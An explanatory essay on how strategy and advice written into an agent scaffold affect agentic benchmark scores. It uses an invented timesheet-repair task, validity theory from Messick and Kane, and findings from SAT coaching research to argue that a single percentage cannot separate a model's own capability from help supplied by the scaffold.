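# Separating model capability from strategy supplied by the scaffold in agentic benchmarks

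## How advice in the scaffold enters a benchmark score

An agentic benchmark tests AI systems on tasks that take many steps. Each task gives the system a goal and a place to work, such as a folder of program code, a web browser or a hospital database, and the benchmark checks at the end whether the system reached the goal. Most earlier tests of language models asked one question and marked one answer. In SWE-bench Verified, which is widely used, each task is a problem report from a popular open-source Python project. The system edits the project's code and passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do.

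A language model cannot complete an agentic task alone. It takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing between calls unless something outside it puts the information back into its prompt. The scaffold, which many sources call a "harness", is the software and text around the model that supply the rest: the prompts, the tools, the memory, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, and the rules for stopping. A model running inside a scaffold is an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, points out that a test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together.

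Scaffolds often include advice on how to solve the tasks. Benchmark builders have ordinary reasons to write it, such as trying to stop an agent from wasting steps or submitting code it never ran. But the score then depends on the advice as well as the model, and the score alone doesn't show how much the advice contributed.

### One run of a task

Each attempt at a task is a trial. The scaffold starts the trial by building a prompt from the task description, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model answers with an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the record of the trial. It then checks whether the trial should end and, if not, builds the next prompt, which includes the result. In a long trial, the record can outgrow the model's input limit. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for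 example, checks the length on every turn and compacts the record when it passes a threshold.

A grader scores the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the model says it has finished or runs out of steps or time. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, and the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a controlled study of agents on medical tasks, write the loop as three procedures. A model $m$ runs in a scaffold $h$ on a task $x$. The state $s_t$ holds everything at step $t$: history, files, plans, remaining budget. Each turn begins with the scaffold building the context $c_t$, which is the text that the model receives:

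$$c_t = C_h(s_t).$$

The model then draws an action $a_t$ from its distribution of possible responses to that text:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

The scaffold carries out the action, which yields an observation $o_t$ and a new state:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid x, s_t, a_t).$$

The turns repeat until the stopping rule $T_h$ ends the trial, and the grader gives the whole sequence a score between 0 and 1.

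The model appears in only one of the three expressions, so strategy from outside it can affect the score in two ways. Written advice goes into $c_t$. This shifts the probabilities of the model's next actions, which depend on the whole prompt, without changing its weights. Strategy written as code goes into $U_h$ or $T_h$ and takes effect without any choice by the model.

### Where strategy can sit

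*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the scaffold into six parts. Each can contain strategy, but the context manager usually contains most of the written strategy.

| Part of the scaffold | What it does | Strategy it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns raw output (terminal text, screenshots, logs) into input for the model | A filter that keeps only the lines near the fault |
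| Context manager | Selects what enters the prompt, and in what form | System prompt, checklist, hint, skill document, learning section |
| Control loop | Orders the steps, repeats them, stops the trial | A fixed sequence of steps; a compulsory review before submission |
| Action interface | Turns the model's output into commands and function calls | Tool descriptions with advice on when to use each tool |
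| State store | Keeps plans, files and notes between steps or between trials | Lessons saved from earlier attempts |
| Verification layer | Checks, blocks or repairs what the agent does | Automatic retries after a failed check |

Advice enters most obviously through the system prompt, the fixed text that opens every trial. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) prints one for SWE-bench Verified with numbered steps that tell the model to explore the code, write a script that reproduces the error, run it, and edit the source. The SWE-bench prompt in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), which follows the open-source coding scaffold OpenHands, is much more detailed. It tells the model to start by rewording the problem in clearer terms, use a specific search command, list possible places for the repair before picking the most likely one, and finish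 by rereading the problem against the completed changes.

A hint is shorter and can give away more of the solution. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) tests how much different pieces of information help a repair agent. In one condition, the prompt lists every location that needs editing, so the agent does not have to search for the fault.

Skill documents are reusable files that an agent loads for a type of task. *Phronix* (2026) describes them as setting out how to do the task, which tools to use in which order, and what to check before moving on. These instructions reflect their author's judgment, so when a benchmark supplies a skill document, the score depends a little on that judgment as well as on the model.

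A learning section, the part of a prompt that records lessons from earlier attempts, is harder to spot because the published prompt may show only an empty slot. The SWE-bench template in *AOrchestra* (2026) has one slot for context from previous attempts and another for recent memory. What the model received depends on what the software put there during the run. Whether the notes count as supplied strategy depends on who wrote them. In *You don't need long context* (2026), the model writes a recap of what worked, what failed and what to do next, and the scaffold puts it back into the prompt after clearing the conversation. The content of the recap is the model's own work, though the headings come from the scaffold. Notes written by a person or another model are supplied strategy. Notes that the same model made in earlier trials at the same task fall in between, because the model produced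 them but used more attempts than the score counts.

Advice in tool descriptions is easy to overlook. *Lita* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of deliberately simple coding agents, criticizes some scaffolds for putting workflow instructions in these descriptions, which then look like a technical manual but steer the model towards a particular solution.

The remaining forms of advice are code. A fixed sequence of steps takes planning away from the model altogether. The scaffold first requests a list of suspicious files, then a repair, then a test. Dai and colleagues argue that this can hide a model's weakness, since a model that could not work out these steps itself has fewer chances to go wrong. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) makes much the same observation in favour of good loops, which make an agent more reliable by limiting the paths it can take, without making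 the model smarter.

Automatic retries are often routine infrastructure, but whether they matter depends on what the benchmark tests. ComtradeBench tests whether an agent can collect records from an unreliable data service, and its original scaffold repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, report that a script with no language model scored 96.8 on this benchmark, against 97.5 for two frontier models. The scorer helped to hide the differences because it checked the form of the submission instead of the records in it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that some retry logic also switches to another model after repeated failures, so a score from such a scaffold can't be attributed to a single model.

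### One task, three prompts

Take an invented task. A small program adds up working hours from timesheets. For a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 it reports −16 hours, because it subtracts the start from the end and takes no account of midnight. The faulty line occurs twice: in the file for daily totals and, copied, in the file for overtime pay. The grader runs hidden tests on both. The bare prompt contains the problem and the means to work on it:

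> The folder /work holds a program that calculates daily totals and overtime from timesheets. For a shift from 22:00 to 06:00, it reports −16 hours instead of 8. Fix the program so that all its results are correct for night shifts. You can run shell commands. Enter "submit" when you have finished.

Here the model has to work out nearly everything: whether to reproduce the error first, where the calculation is, why the result is negative, that a second copy exists, how to test the repair and when to stop. Some real benchmarks are designed this way. The prompt in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) contains no modelling hints or suggested methods, and the agent must infer which numbers matter. However, each command-line scaffold in that benchmark adds its own general system prompt before the task, so the model may receive guidance even when the task description contains none.

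The second version adds a checklist to the same text:

> 1. Read the files that calculate hours.
> 2. Write a short script that reproduces the error, and run it.
> 3. Find the cause and edit the code.
> 4. Run the script again, then try other shifts.
> 5. Reread the task and compare it with your changes before you submit.

The scaffold now supplies the order of work and the instruction to check, but the model still has to find the cause, get the arithmetic right and discover the second copy. Step 5 might lead it to think of overtime, but only if it connects the words "all its results" with a file it has not yet opened. A model that tends to submit its first idea could gain a lot from this list, while one that would have checked anyway gains little and may lose a few steps following instructions it did not need.

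In the third version a learning section takes the checklist's place:

> Lessons from earlier attempts:
> - The overtime file has its own copy of the hours calculation, so attempts that repaired only the daily totals failed.
> - Adding 24 to a negative result gives the right length for a night shift.

The model has little left to do except open two files, make the edit and confirm that it works. The first lesson gives away the discovery that most failing runs would have missed, and the second is the repair itself. A pass still shows that the model can carry out a known repair in unfamiliar code, but it is no longer evidence that the model can find a fault. Lessons can be more general. If the section had contained only the advice to search for copies of any faulty line, perhaps learned on other programs, the model would have had to recognize that the advice applied here and work out the arithmetic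 itself.

All three versions have the same grader and the same title. A results page that lists only the benchmark, the model and the percentage would not distinguish them.

### Three readings of one number

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways people read a benchmark score. People who compare models across papers treat it as a property of the model, people who follow a benchmark over the years treat it as a sign of progress in the field, and people who are choosing a product treat it as a property of the agent. Only the last reading follows directly from the score, because the trials tested an agent, and even that reading applies only to the tasks, scaffold version and budget used.

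The other two need an extra premise. Crediting the model assumes that the scaffold didn't supply the ability in question, or that the result would hold under a different scaffold. Crediting the field with progress in models assumes that scaffolds didn't change. If last year's entry had the bare timesheet prompt and this year's has the lessons, part of the rise is due to whoever collected the lessons.

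In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on a benchmark of puzzle games with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's scaffold. That title corrects the mistake of crediting the model alone, but wrongly credits the scaffold alone, which solved no puzzles without the model. Both figures are valid as scores of two different agents.

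A score gap between two scaffolds can come from differences other than advice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a large gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from keeping the model's reasoning between steps and compacting long histories. Neither setting includes advice on how to solve the puzzles. Measuring the effect of supplied strategy requires a comparison in which only the strategy changes.

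The checklist plausibly just brings out an ability that the model already has, since a model that repairs the program once it is reminded to run the code knows how to repair it. The lessons are much less likely to be doing only that, because they contain facts about this program that the model had not found. How much help is acceptable depends on the construct, meaning the ability that the test's designers want to measure, and designers often leave that unstated.

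Confusing a model's capability with advice from its scaffold is most obviously misleading when people compare models. Suppose that model A passes 40% of trials with the bare timesheet prompt and 90% with the lessons, and that model B passes 60% with the bare prompt. A leaderboard could accurately list A at 90% and B at 60%, but a reader who concluded that A is better at finding faults would be wrong, because B does better when both get the bare prompt. This is hard to detect when developers publish scores but keep their evaluation software confidential, a practice that Dai and colleagues criticise. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page at least lists the scaffold and the model in separate columns. Running every model in one scaffold is fairer still, but the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold, since the same advice can help one model more than another.

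Scoring the agent is right for a buyer, provided the agent tested is the one being sold. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, lists procurement decisions among the uses of benchmark results. A company that buys the timesheet agent because of its 90% score will run it on programs for which nobody has collected lessons, and should expect a score nearer 40%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed the effects of scaffolds in public leaderboard data, recommend testing with the scaffold that will be used in deployment.

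Estimates of dangerous capabilities can be too low or too high. If the question is what a determined person could achieve with a model, for instance in breaking into computer systems, testing with a bare prompt may understate the danger, because that person can write checklists and collect lessons. To estimate maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues suggest running several scaffolds and taking the best result. They add that a leaked scaffold could make many models more capable at once, and that the one behind Anthropic's coding product Claude Code has already leaked by accident. If the question is instead what a model could do with no human help, a high score that relies on lessons from people overstates the danger. The two questions call for different prompts, so an evaluator can't answer both with one percentage.

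## Stating what the score is meant to show

The same percentage on an agentic benchmark can support several conclusions, and a line of advice in the scaffold can invalidate one without affecting another. An evaluator should therefore first write down the conclusion the score has to support, ideally before reading the scaffold's code or seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to settle on whatever claim the test fits. Exam designers have dealt with the same problem for decades, and most of their vocabulary applies to benchmarks.

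### Validity and what threatens it

In educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and reasoning support a conclusion drawn from a score. Older textbooks listed three kinds: whether the questions cover the subject, whether the scores predict some outcome, and whether they reflect an underlying trait. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) combined all three into a single question about what a score means. In this view, validity is a property of an interpretation of the score, not of the test. The American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect and requires anyone who proposes a new interpretation to supply separate evidence for it. A leaderboard reader who treats an agent's score as a fact about the model is therefore proposing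 a new interpretation and needs to justify it.

Messick describes two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ reliably for reasons unrelated to the construct. Because these differences recur each time the test is repeated, an evaluator can't average them away. For example, running every task fifty times with a checklist in the prompt gives a very precise estimate of how well the model does with the checklist, but doesn't show how well it would do without one.

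Irrelevant variance can lower or raise scores. In Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty, needlessly hard wording on a test of subject knowledge gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge deserves. A clumsy interface lowers an agent's score in the same way. Suppose the timesheet program from the previous section comes with an editing tool that rejects any change unless the model first retypes the surrounding lines exactly, including spaces. A model could find both copies of the faulty line and still fail because the tool rejects its edits. Replacing the tool would be access support, like large print for a candidate with poor eyesight. It would remove an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested without telling the model how to solve the task.

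Irrelevant easiness arises when something in the test lets people succeed without the ability being tested. Messick mentions a reading passage that some pupils already know, and a sight-reading test on a piece the musician has already practised. The timesheet checklist has a similar effect if the construct is planning, because a model that would otherwise have submitted its first guess can succeed by following the checklist. The checklist also causes underrepresentation, because a model that is given the order of work doesn't have to choose one.

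Realistic tasks contain many clues of their own, some of them legitimate. Many software projects include a file that explains how to run the tests. Finding and reading that file is part of a programmer's job, so a model that does so is showing the ability being tested. If the evaluator copies the same sentences into the system prompt, the model no longer has to look for them. Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is "tricky and contentious", and gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. That skill is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Whether a checklist is a flaw therefore depends on the construct the test is meant to measure.

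### The chain from score to conclusion

The argument-based approach of Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives evaluators a starting point that Messick's list of threats lacks: first state the claims that lead from the test performance to the final conclusion, then evaluate them. People often skimp on the first step. In *The interpretation-use argument*, a worked example from the training of exercise physiologists, Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) complain that studies in their field tend to report whatever evidence is at hand without saying what it is evidence for.

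Kane usually describes four inferences, which the primer *Validation of educational assessments* explains as stages that any assessment passes through. Scoring goes from what the test-taker did to a mark. Generalisation goes from the marks on these tasks to performance on the whole range of similar tasks. Extrapolation goes from test performance to real-life performance, and decision goes from there to an action, such as hiring someone. Any of these inferences can fail while the others hold, and strong evidence for one does not make up for a failure in another.

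Kane intended the four inferences as examples, not a fixed list. Raymond and colleagues report that designers of language tests routinely add an inference called explanation between generalisation and extrapolation. It attributes the performance to the ability the test was built to measure. A claim that one model did better because it plans better needs this extra step, since it includes a cause as well as a result.

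Take an invented benchmark of 200 repair tasks like the timesheet one, all with the five-step checklist in the prompt. Model A passes 80% and model B passes 60%, and someone concludes that model A plans better than model B. Written out, the argument looks like this:

| Inference | Conclusion at this step | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A repaired 160 programs and B repaired 120 | The hidden tests accept correct repairs and reject wrong ones |
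| Generalisation | A would repair more programs than B on new tasks of this kind | The 200 tasks represent their kind fairly, and the gap is too large for chance |
| **Explanation: the checklist breaks this link** | A repairs more programs because it plans better | The models had to make their own plans, and no other ability accounts for the gap |
| Extrapolation | A will plan better than B in other work | Planning a small repair resembles planning elsewhere |
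| Decision | Choose A for work that needs planning | Better planning justifies any difference in price or risk |

Even when an accurate grader and a large sample make the first two steps sound, the conclusion can still fail at the third step because the prompt contained the plan. Extrapolation and decision are then unsupported.

Raymond and colleagues lay out each inference using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which helps find this kind of break. In this example, the model's datum is that A passes more tasks than B, and its claim is that A plans better. The warrant, which justifies inferring the claim from the datum, is that passing these tasks takes planning. The rebuttal, which states when the warrant would not hold, is "unless the plan came from somewhere else". An evaluator who has written down the rebuttal knows to check whether the scaffold supplied the plan.

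A little arithmetic shows how badly the broken link can mislead. Suppose that a model passes a task only if it has a workable plan and then carries it out. Let $p$ be the probability that it finds a workable plan by itself, and $e$ the probability that it carries out a workable plan once it has one. With the bare prompt, its pass rate is

$$S_{\text{bare}} = p \cdot e.$$

If the checklist always supplies a workable plan, the pass rate becomes

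$$S_{\text{checklist}} = e.$$

The expression no longer includes planning. Let A have $p = 0.6$ and $e = 0.8$, and let B have $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.6$. With the checklist, A scores 80% and B scores 60%, as in the invented benchmark. With the bare prompt, A scores 48% and B scores 54%. B is much better at planning, but the score with the checklist doesn't show this because it depends only on careful execution. Adding tasks would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

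The bare prompt doesn't isolate planning either. A third model with $p = 0.7$ and $e = 0.9$ would score 63%, above B's 54%, despite planning worse. Under these assumptions, dividing the bare score by the checklist score gives $p$ for each model (0.48/0.80 = 0.6 for A, and 0.54/0.60 = 0.9 for B). Real checklists won't fit the assumptions exactly, because some supply poor plans and others also change how the model carries out the work. But the example suggests that a claim about planning usually needs scores from more than one condition.

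### One checklist under different claims

The checklist is a problem only because the claim was about planning. If the claim were "model A can follow a written procedure", the checklist would be part of the construct, and removing it would leave the model with no procedure to follow. The same benchmark would then have a problem with its scoring. The hidden tests check only the repaired program, so a model that ignored all five steps and guessed well would pass. The evaluator would also have to check whether the model ran a script that reproduced the error before it edited anything, and whether it ran the script again afterwards. Messick asks for similar evidence in human testing, where researchers have people think aloud or track their eye movements to see whether they use the processes the test is supposed to measure. This evidence is easier to get for agents, because the record of a trial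 contains every command.

Suppose an office wants to know whether a repair product built on model A will work on the office's programs. If the product ships with the checklist, the checklist is harmless, and testing without it would give the office the wrong answer. The office has no reason to care whether a good plan came from the model or the vendor, so the argument doesn't need the explanation step. Messick makes the same allowance for reading skill, which distorts a test of subject knowledge but is relevant to predicting performance in a job that requires both.

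Most of the office's risk comes from extrapolation, because its programs may not resemble those in the benchmark. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) suggest testing this step directly in medicine by comparing a model's accuracy on exam-style case descriptions with its accuracy on similar cases in hospital records. The office could run the product on a few dozen old repair jobs whose correct outcomes it already knows.

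| Claim | Role of the checklist | Step that needs most scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| The model can find a plan | Irrelevant easiness | Explanation |
| The model can follow a procedure | Part of the construct | Scoring |
| This product works in our office | Harmless if the product includes it | Extrapolation |

### How well benchmark papers state their claims

Benchmark papers often leave vague what their scores are meant to show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts coded how each paper defined, tested and scored its subject. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) concerned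 a disputed concept, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These figures are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (about 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, and it ends before the agentic benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. Practice may have improved since then, though the newer tests have more components and so more to define.

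Bean and colleagues found that about 61% of the papers described their subject as a composite of several abilities. They cite a benchmark of "agentic capabilities" that combines recognising what the user wants, alignment, and producing structured output. Almost any advice in the scaffold's prompt helps with some part of a construct that broad, and a single percentage can't show which part. They recommend measuring the parts separately where possible. They also found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output, such as a strict data format, which can cause a model to fail even when it has the right answer. They suggest testing formatting on its own and allowing retries, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

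They also warn that complex instructions can hurt weaker models more than strong ones. The checklist, which so far has only made tasks easier, could therefore also make them harder, because a long list of steps could confuse a weak model or use up its budget. The same text would then produce irrelevant easiness for one model and irrelevant difficulty for another, so the direction of the effect needs to be measured.

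Bean and colleagues' discussion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, includes a small-scale version of the scaffold problem. The benchmark's creators wanted to test reasoning and worried that arithmetic mistakes would get in the way, so they gave their own model a calculator. Other people's models might not have one, and then part of any score gap would come from the calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest that the benchmark itself let models answer with an expression that the grader evaluates. Every model would then get the same help with arithmetic, which the benchmark was not meant to test.

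They also suggest including what does not count in the definition of a disputed construct, which requires no extra resources. Their example is that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. For planning, the equivalent would be that carrying out steps listed in the prompt is not planning.

### Checking a claim against other scores

Removing the checklist fixes one fault in the explanation step, but it doesn't prove that the remaining differences come from planning. Comparing scores with those on other tests can provide some evidence. If two benchmarks both measure planning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, a history quiz. This is discriminant validity, and without it the scores may reflect only how good a model is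 in general.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by one of the authors of the 445-paper review, tries to put numbers on this. The starting point is the latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer hidden traits from test scores:

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ lists one model's scores on several benchmarks, and $f$ lists its levels on a smaller number of hidden capabilities. The matrix $L$ records how strongly each benchmark depends on each capability, and $e$ is error. A planning benchmark should have a large entry in $L$ for planning and smaller entries for the other capabilities.

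When applied to language models, this method tends to find one dominant factor that raises every score. Kearns describes an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Kearns argues that such factors largely reflect model size rather than general intelligence, and that size isn't a capability but something developers can look up. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. On results from a large public leaderboard, this model removed the dominant factor and fit better than ordinary factor models on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than models based on scaling laws, which forecast performance from size.

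This lets evaluators test the explanation step with data as well as argue for it. It also shows how a shared cause can be mistaken for an ability, and a scaffold could be such a cause. If two planning benchmarks both put the same checklist in the prompt, their scores may agree closely because both reward models that follow checklists well. The correlation alone would then look like evidence that both measure planning. Kearns's model accounts for size but not for the scaffold, so it can't detect this without an extension. The method also needs results from many models, and Kearns cautions that the available ones are an odd sample because developers may release only those that did well in internal tests, and the field changes quickly. Evaluators with a single new benchmark and results from a dozen models will have to rely mostly on the written argument.

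### Whether a model has capabilities of its own

All of this assumes that the model has a planning ability of its own, which a scaffold can reveal or distort. A sceptic could object that it doesn't, because a model outside any scaffold does nothing that a benchmark could score. Even the bare timesheet prompt comes with a shell, a loop and a step limit, all of which somebody chose. On this view, "what the model can do by itself" would describe a situation that never occurs, and only agents would have capabilities.

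The objection is a serious one for language models. Alaa and colleagues compare benchmarks to psychological tests, with the model as the subject and the benchmark as the instrument, but a scaffold doesn't fit neatly into either role. If it is part of the subject, the score describes an agent, and if it is part of the instrument, every change of scaffold produces a different test. A human candidate's desk and pencil rarely affect the score enough to raise this question, but a model's setup can. For example, two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

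However, many properties exist only relative to conditions. Sugar dissolves in water and hardly at all in oil. Solubility is still a property of the sugar, but chemists state it for a particular solvent and temperature. Human abilities are similar to some extent. Raymond and colleagues treat a trainee's competence as something observers infer from performance in a workplace that itself helps or hinders the trainee. Messick likewise holds that scores depend on the context of the assessment as well as on the person, and that evidence is needed to establish whether their meaning carries over to other contexts.

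The same approach works for models. Let $H$ be a stated set of scaffolds, for example all those that provide a shell, the task description and at least 50 steps, but no advice on method. Let $p_m(h)$ be the share of tasks for which model $m$ finds a workable plan in scaffold $h$. Then "A plans better than B, relative to $H$" can mean

$$p_A(h) > p_B(h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } H.$$

This is a claim about models, because it compares them under the same conditions and must hold for every scaffold in the set. It is also falsifiable, since it fails if A leads in one of these scaffolds and B in another. The evaluator must then either narrow the set or report that the order depends on the scaffold. A weaker version would compare averages over $H$, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each scaffold.

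The sceptic is right that whether A plans better than B may have no definite answer unless the conditions are specified, and the choice of $H$ is partly a judgment about which conditions matter. Even a scaffold that gives no advice isn't neutral. If A's developer trained it with one set of tools and the test supplies another, A may do badly for reasons unrelated to planning. These are good reasons to publish the conditions with the score, so that people who care about different ones can see that the result doesn't cover them.

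For the timesheet benchmark, a usable claim might read:

> Model A finds a workable order of steps for repairing small Python programs more often than model B when both have a shell, the task description, at least 50 steps and no advice on method. Following steps listed in the prompt does not count as finding them.

An evaluator can compare this with the scaffold line by line. The shell is allowed, but the five-step checklist is not, nor is a tool description with an instruction to reproduce the error before editing.

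## What research on test coaching found

An evaluator who bans advice on method from a benchmark assumes that such advice changes scores enough to matter. Researchers have measured this in human test-takers since the early 1950s, mostly with the SAT, an admissions test for American colleges. *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference* (Briggs, 2002) reviews 32 studies of coaching. Coaching here means short-term, systematic preparation, which can include revising the subject, practising on test questions and learning test-taking strategies. The better-designed studies mostly point to a small positive effect, well below what coaching companies have advertised.

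For most of this period the SAT had a verbal and a mathematics section, each scored from 200 to 800. The standard deviation was roughly 100 to 120 points per section, so a gain of 10 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation. A single student's score is uncertain by about 30 points, so a 10-point effect shows up only in averages over many students. Around 2002, companies such as Kaplan and The Princeton Review charged roughly $800 for 30 to 40 hours of teaching and claimed average gains of 100 to 140 points for the two sections combined.

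### Raw gains and coaching effects

One such figure came from a study that Kaplan commissioned in 1995. According to Education Week (2001), students who had spent 36 hours in a Kaplan course scored on average 120 points higher on the SAT than they had on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the test. The study had no control group, so the 120 points are a raw gain, the score after the course minus the score before it. *Coaching for the SAT* (Powers, 1993) lists treating a raw gain as the effect of coaching among the common misconceptions in this field. Students also improve because they have had more months of school, are more familiar with the test the second time, and study on their own. The coaching effect is only the part of the gain they would not have made without the course.

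Nobody can observe what coached students would have gained without their course, so researchers substitute the gain of students who took none. Let $G_C$ be the average gain of the coached group, $G_U$ the average gain of the uncoached group, and $G_0$ the gain that the coached group would have made without coaching. Then

$$G_C - G_U = (G_C - G_0) + (G_0 - G_U).$$

The left side is the researcher's estimate. The first bracket on the right is the true coaching effect and the second is bias, which disappears only if the uncoached students improve as fast as the coached students would have without coaching.

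In an invented example, students who take a mathematics coaching course improve from 480 points to 540, a gain of 60. Students nationally who take the test twice gain 20 points on average, which suggests a coaching effect of 40. But the students who paid for the course also take more mathematics at school and work through practice books at home. Uncoached students with the same starting scores, classes and study habits gain 50 points, which lowers the estimated coaching effect to 10. In the equation, 40 = 10 + 30, so three quarters of the first estimate was improvement that would have happened without the course.

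The gap in real studies was about as large. DerSimonian and Laird (*Harvard Educational Review*, 1983) combined the published results and found that comparisons with national norms gave effects four to five times larger than studies with matched or randomly assigned control groups. The better-controlled studies showed gains of about 10 points, and their results varied much less.

Selection probably explains much of this difference, but not necessarily all of it. Two of the main studies without control groups, by Pallone and Marron in the 1960s, took place at private schools that prepared boys for military academies and selective colleges. Some of the boys had already finished high school and were spending an extra year on preparation. Pallone reported a raw verbal gain of 98 points after a daily six-week reading course, while students nationally who took the verbal section twice gained about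 35. The gap between those gains includes the effects of everything else that happened to an unusually determined group, not just the course. However, these courses were long, from 45 hours to about 300, and they taught reading and subject matter more than test technique. Some of the extra gain may therefore be a real effect of the teaching, but a comparison with national norms can't show how much.

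Even a local control group can give a misleading estimate of the coaching effect. In a 1955 study, French compared the mathematics gains at one coached school with those at two uncoached schools. The coaching effect was 18 points when measured against one uncoached school and 6 points against the other.

### What the controlled studies found

The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, paid for the first three controlled studies, including French's. Coached students got up to 20 hours of drill, practice and feedback at school, and the largest effect on either section was about 20 points. *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT* (Messick, 1980) averaged the controlled studies of the 1950s and 1960s with two more recent ones and found effects of about 9 points for verbal and 13 for mathematics. Later work by researchers elsewhere found similar effects. This matters because the Educational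 Testing Service, which published Messick's review, also develops the SAT, and a reader might reasonably suspect it of wanting small numbers.

A much larger study came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising. In 1976 it began an investigation of coaching companies around New York, using subpoenas to get their enrolment records and the students' scores. The data covered 556 coached and 1,566 uncoached students. Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, describes how successive analysts got very different results from the same records for "Company A", whose course lasted 40 hours:

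| Analysis of Company A | What the analysts adjusted for | Verbal effect | Mathematics effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's Boston office, 1978 | Nothing | 55 | 40 |
| FTC's consumer protection bureau, 1979 | School record, social background, earlier test experience | 30 | 30 |
| Rock, 1980 | Faster progress among students who chose coaching | 17 | No new estimate |

Rock looked at students who had taken the PSAT once and the SAT twice, and who enrolled in the course only after their first SAT. Their verbal scores were rising faster than the control group's even before the coaching, so part of the apparent effect came from differences between the students rather than from the course. (Messick gives 11 points for verbal and 30 for mathematics after this kind of adjustment, so the accounts don't agree exactly.) At Company B, where the course lasted 24 hours, the reanalyses showed negligible effects.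 Messick also warned that even the adjusted figures for Company A combine coaching with self-selection, because students were not randomly assigned.

Two later studies used national samples. Powers and Rock surveyed students who took the SAT in 1995 and 1996. A simple comparison of coached and uncoached students put the effect of coaching at 8 points for verbal and 18 for mathematics. Five statistical methods of correcting for differences between the groups put the combined effect between 22 and 34 points. Only 63% of the students Powers and Rock contacted replied, and none of the five methods could correct for any bias this introduced. Briggs used a government survey that followed students through high school into the early 1990s. Education Week reported the resulting estimates as 14 to 15 points for mathematics and 6 to 8 for verbal.

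It is reassuring that the two studies agree, since they used different students and data, but the answer still depends on assumptions about why students choose coaching. In the 2002 dissertation, Briggs applied the Heckman model, which tries to correct for reasons the survey did not record. Its two most plausible versions gave a total gain of about 60 points, double the 30 from ordinary regression, and small changes to the model's assumptions changed the estimate a lot. Briggs later judged that commercial coaching adds about 30 points in total, or very roughly 0.15 standard deviations per section.

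In Becker's 1990 meta-analysis of 25 reports on SAT coaching, the average effect depended on which studies were included. It was 30 points per section across all of them, but 8 points for verbal and 19 for mathematics in the published studies with control groups. Briggs criticises the larger average because Becker used the FTC's unadjusted 55 points and, for 13 of the 70 estimates, filled in a missing control group with gains from other studies. When Briggs used Becker's models to predict 24 results from outside the original analysis, the typical error was 14 to 29 points, about as large as the effects.

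Some researchers have found larger effects. A 2012 review by Montgomery and Lilly found average effects of 23.5 points for verbal and 32.7 for mathematics across ten experimental studies. FairTest's *Redux* reports that Jack Kaplan, who taught his own small mathematics course, estimated an effect of 63 points after subtracting a control group's gain of 15. FairTest is an advocacy group critical of standardised tests, and the study of Kaplan's course in Briggs's review had only 18 students, from affluent suburbs, whose families had paid for the course. Eighteen students are too few to overturn the national estimates, though an unusually good teacher may well do better than the average course.

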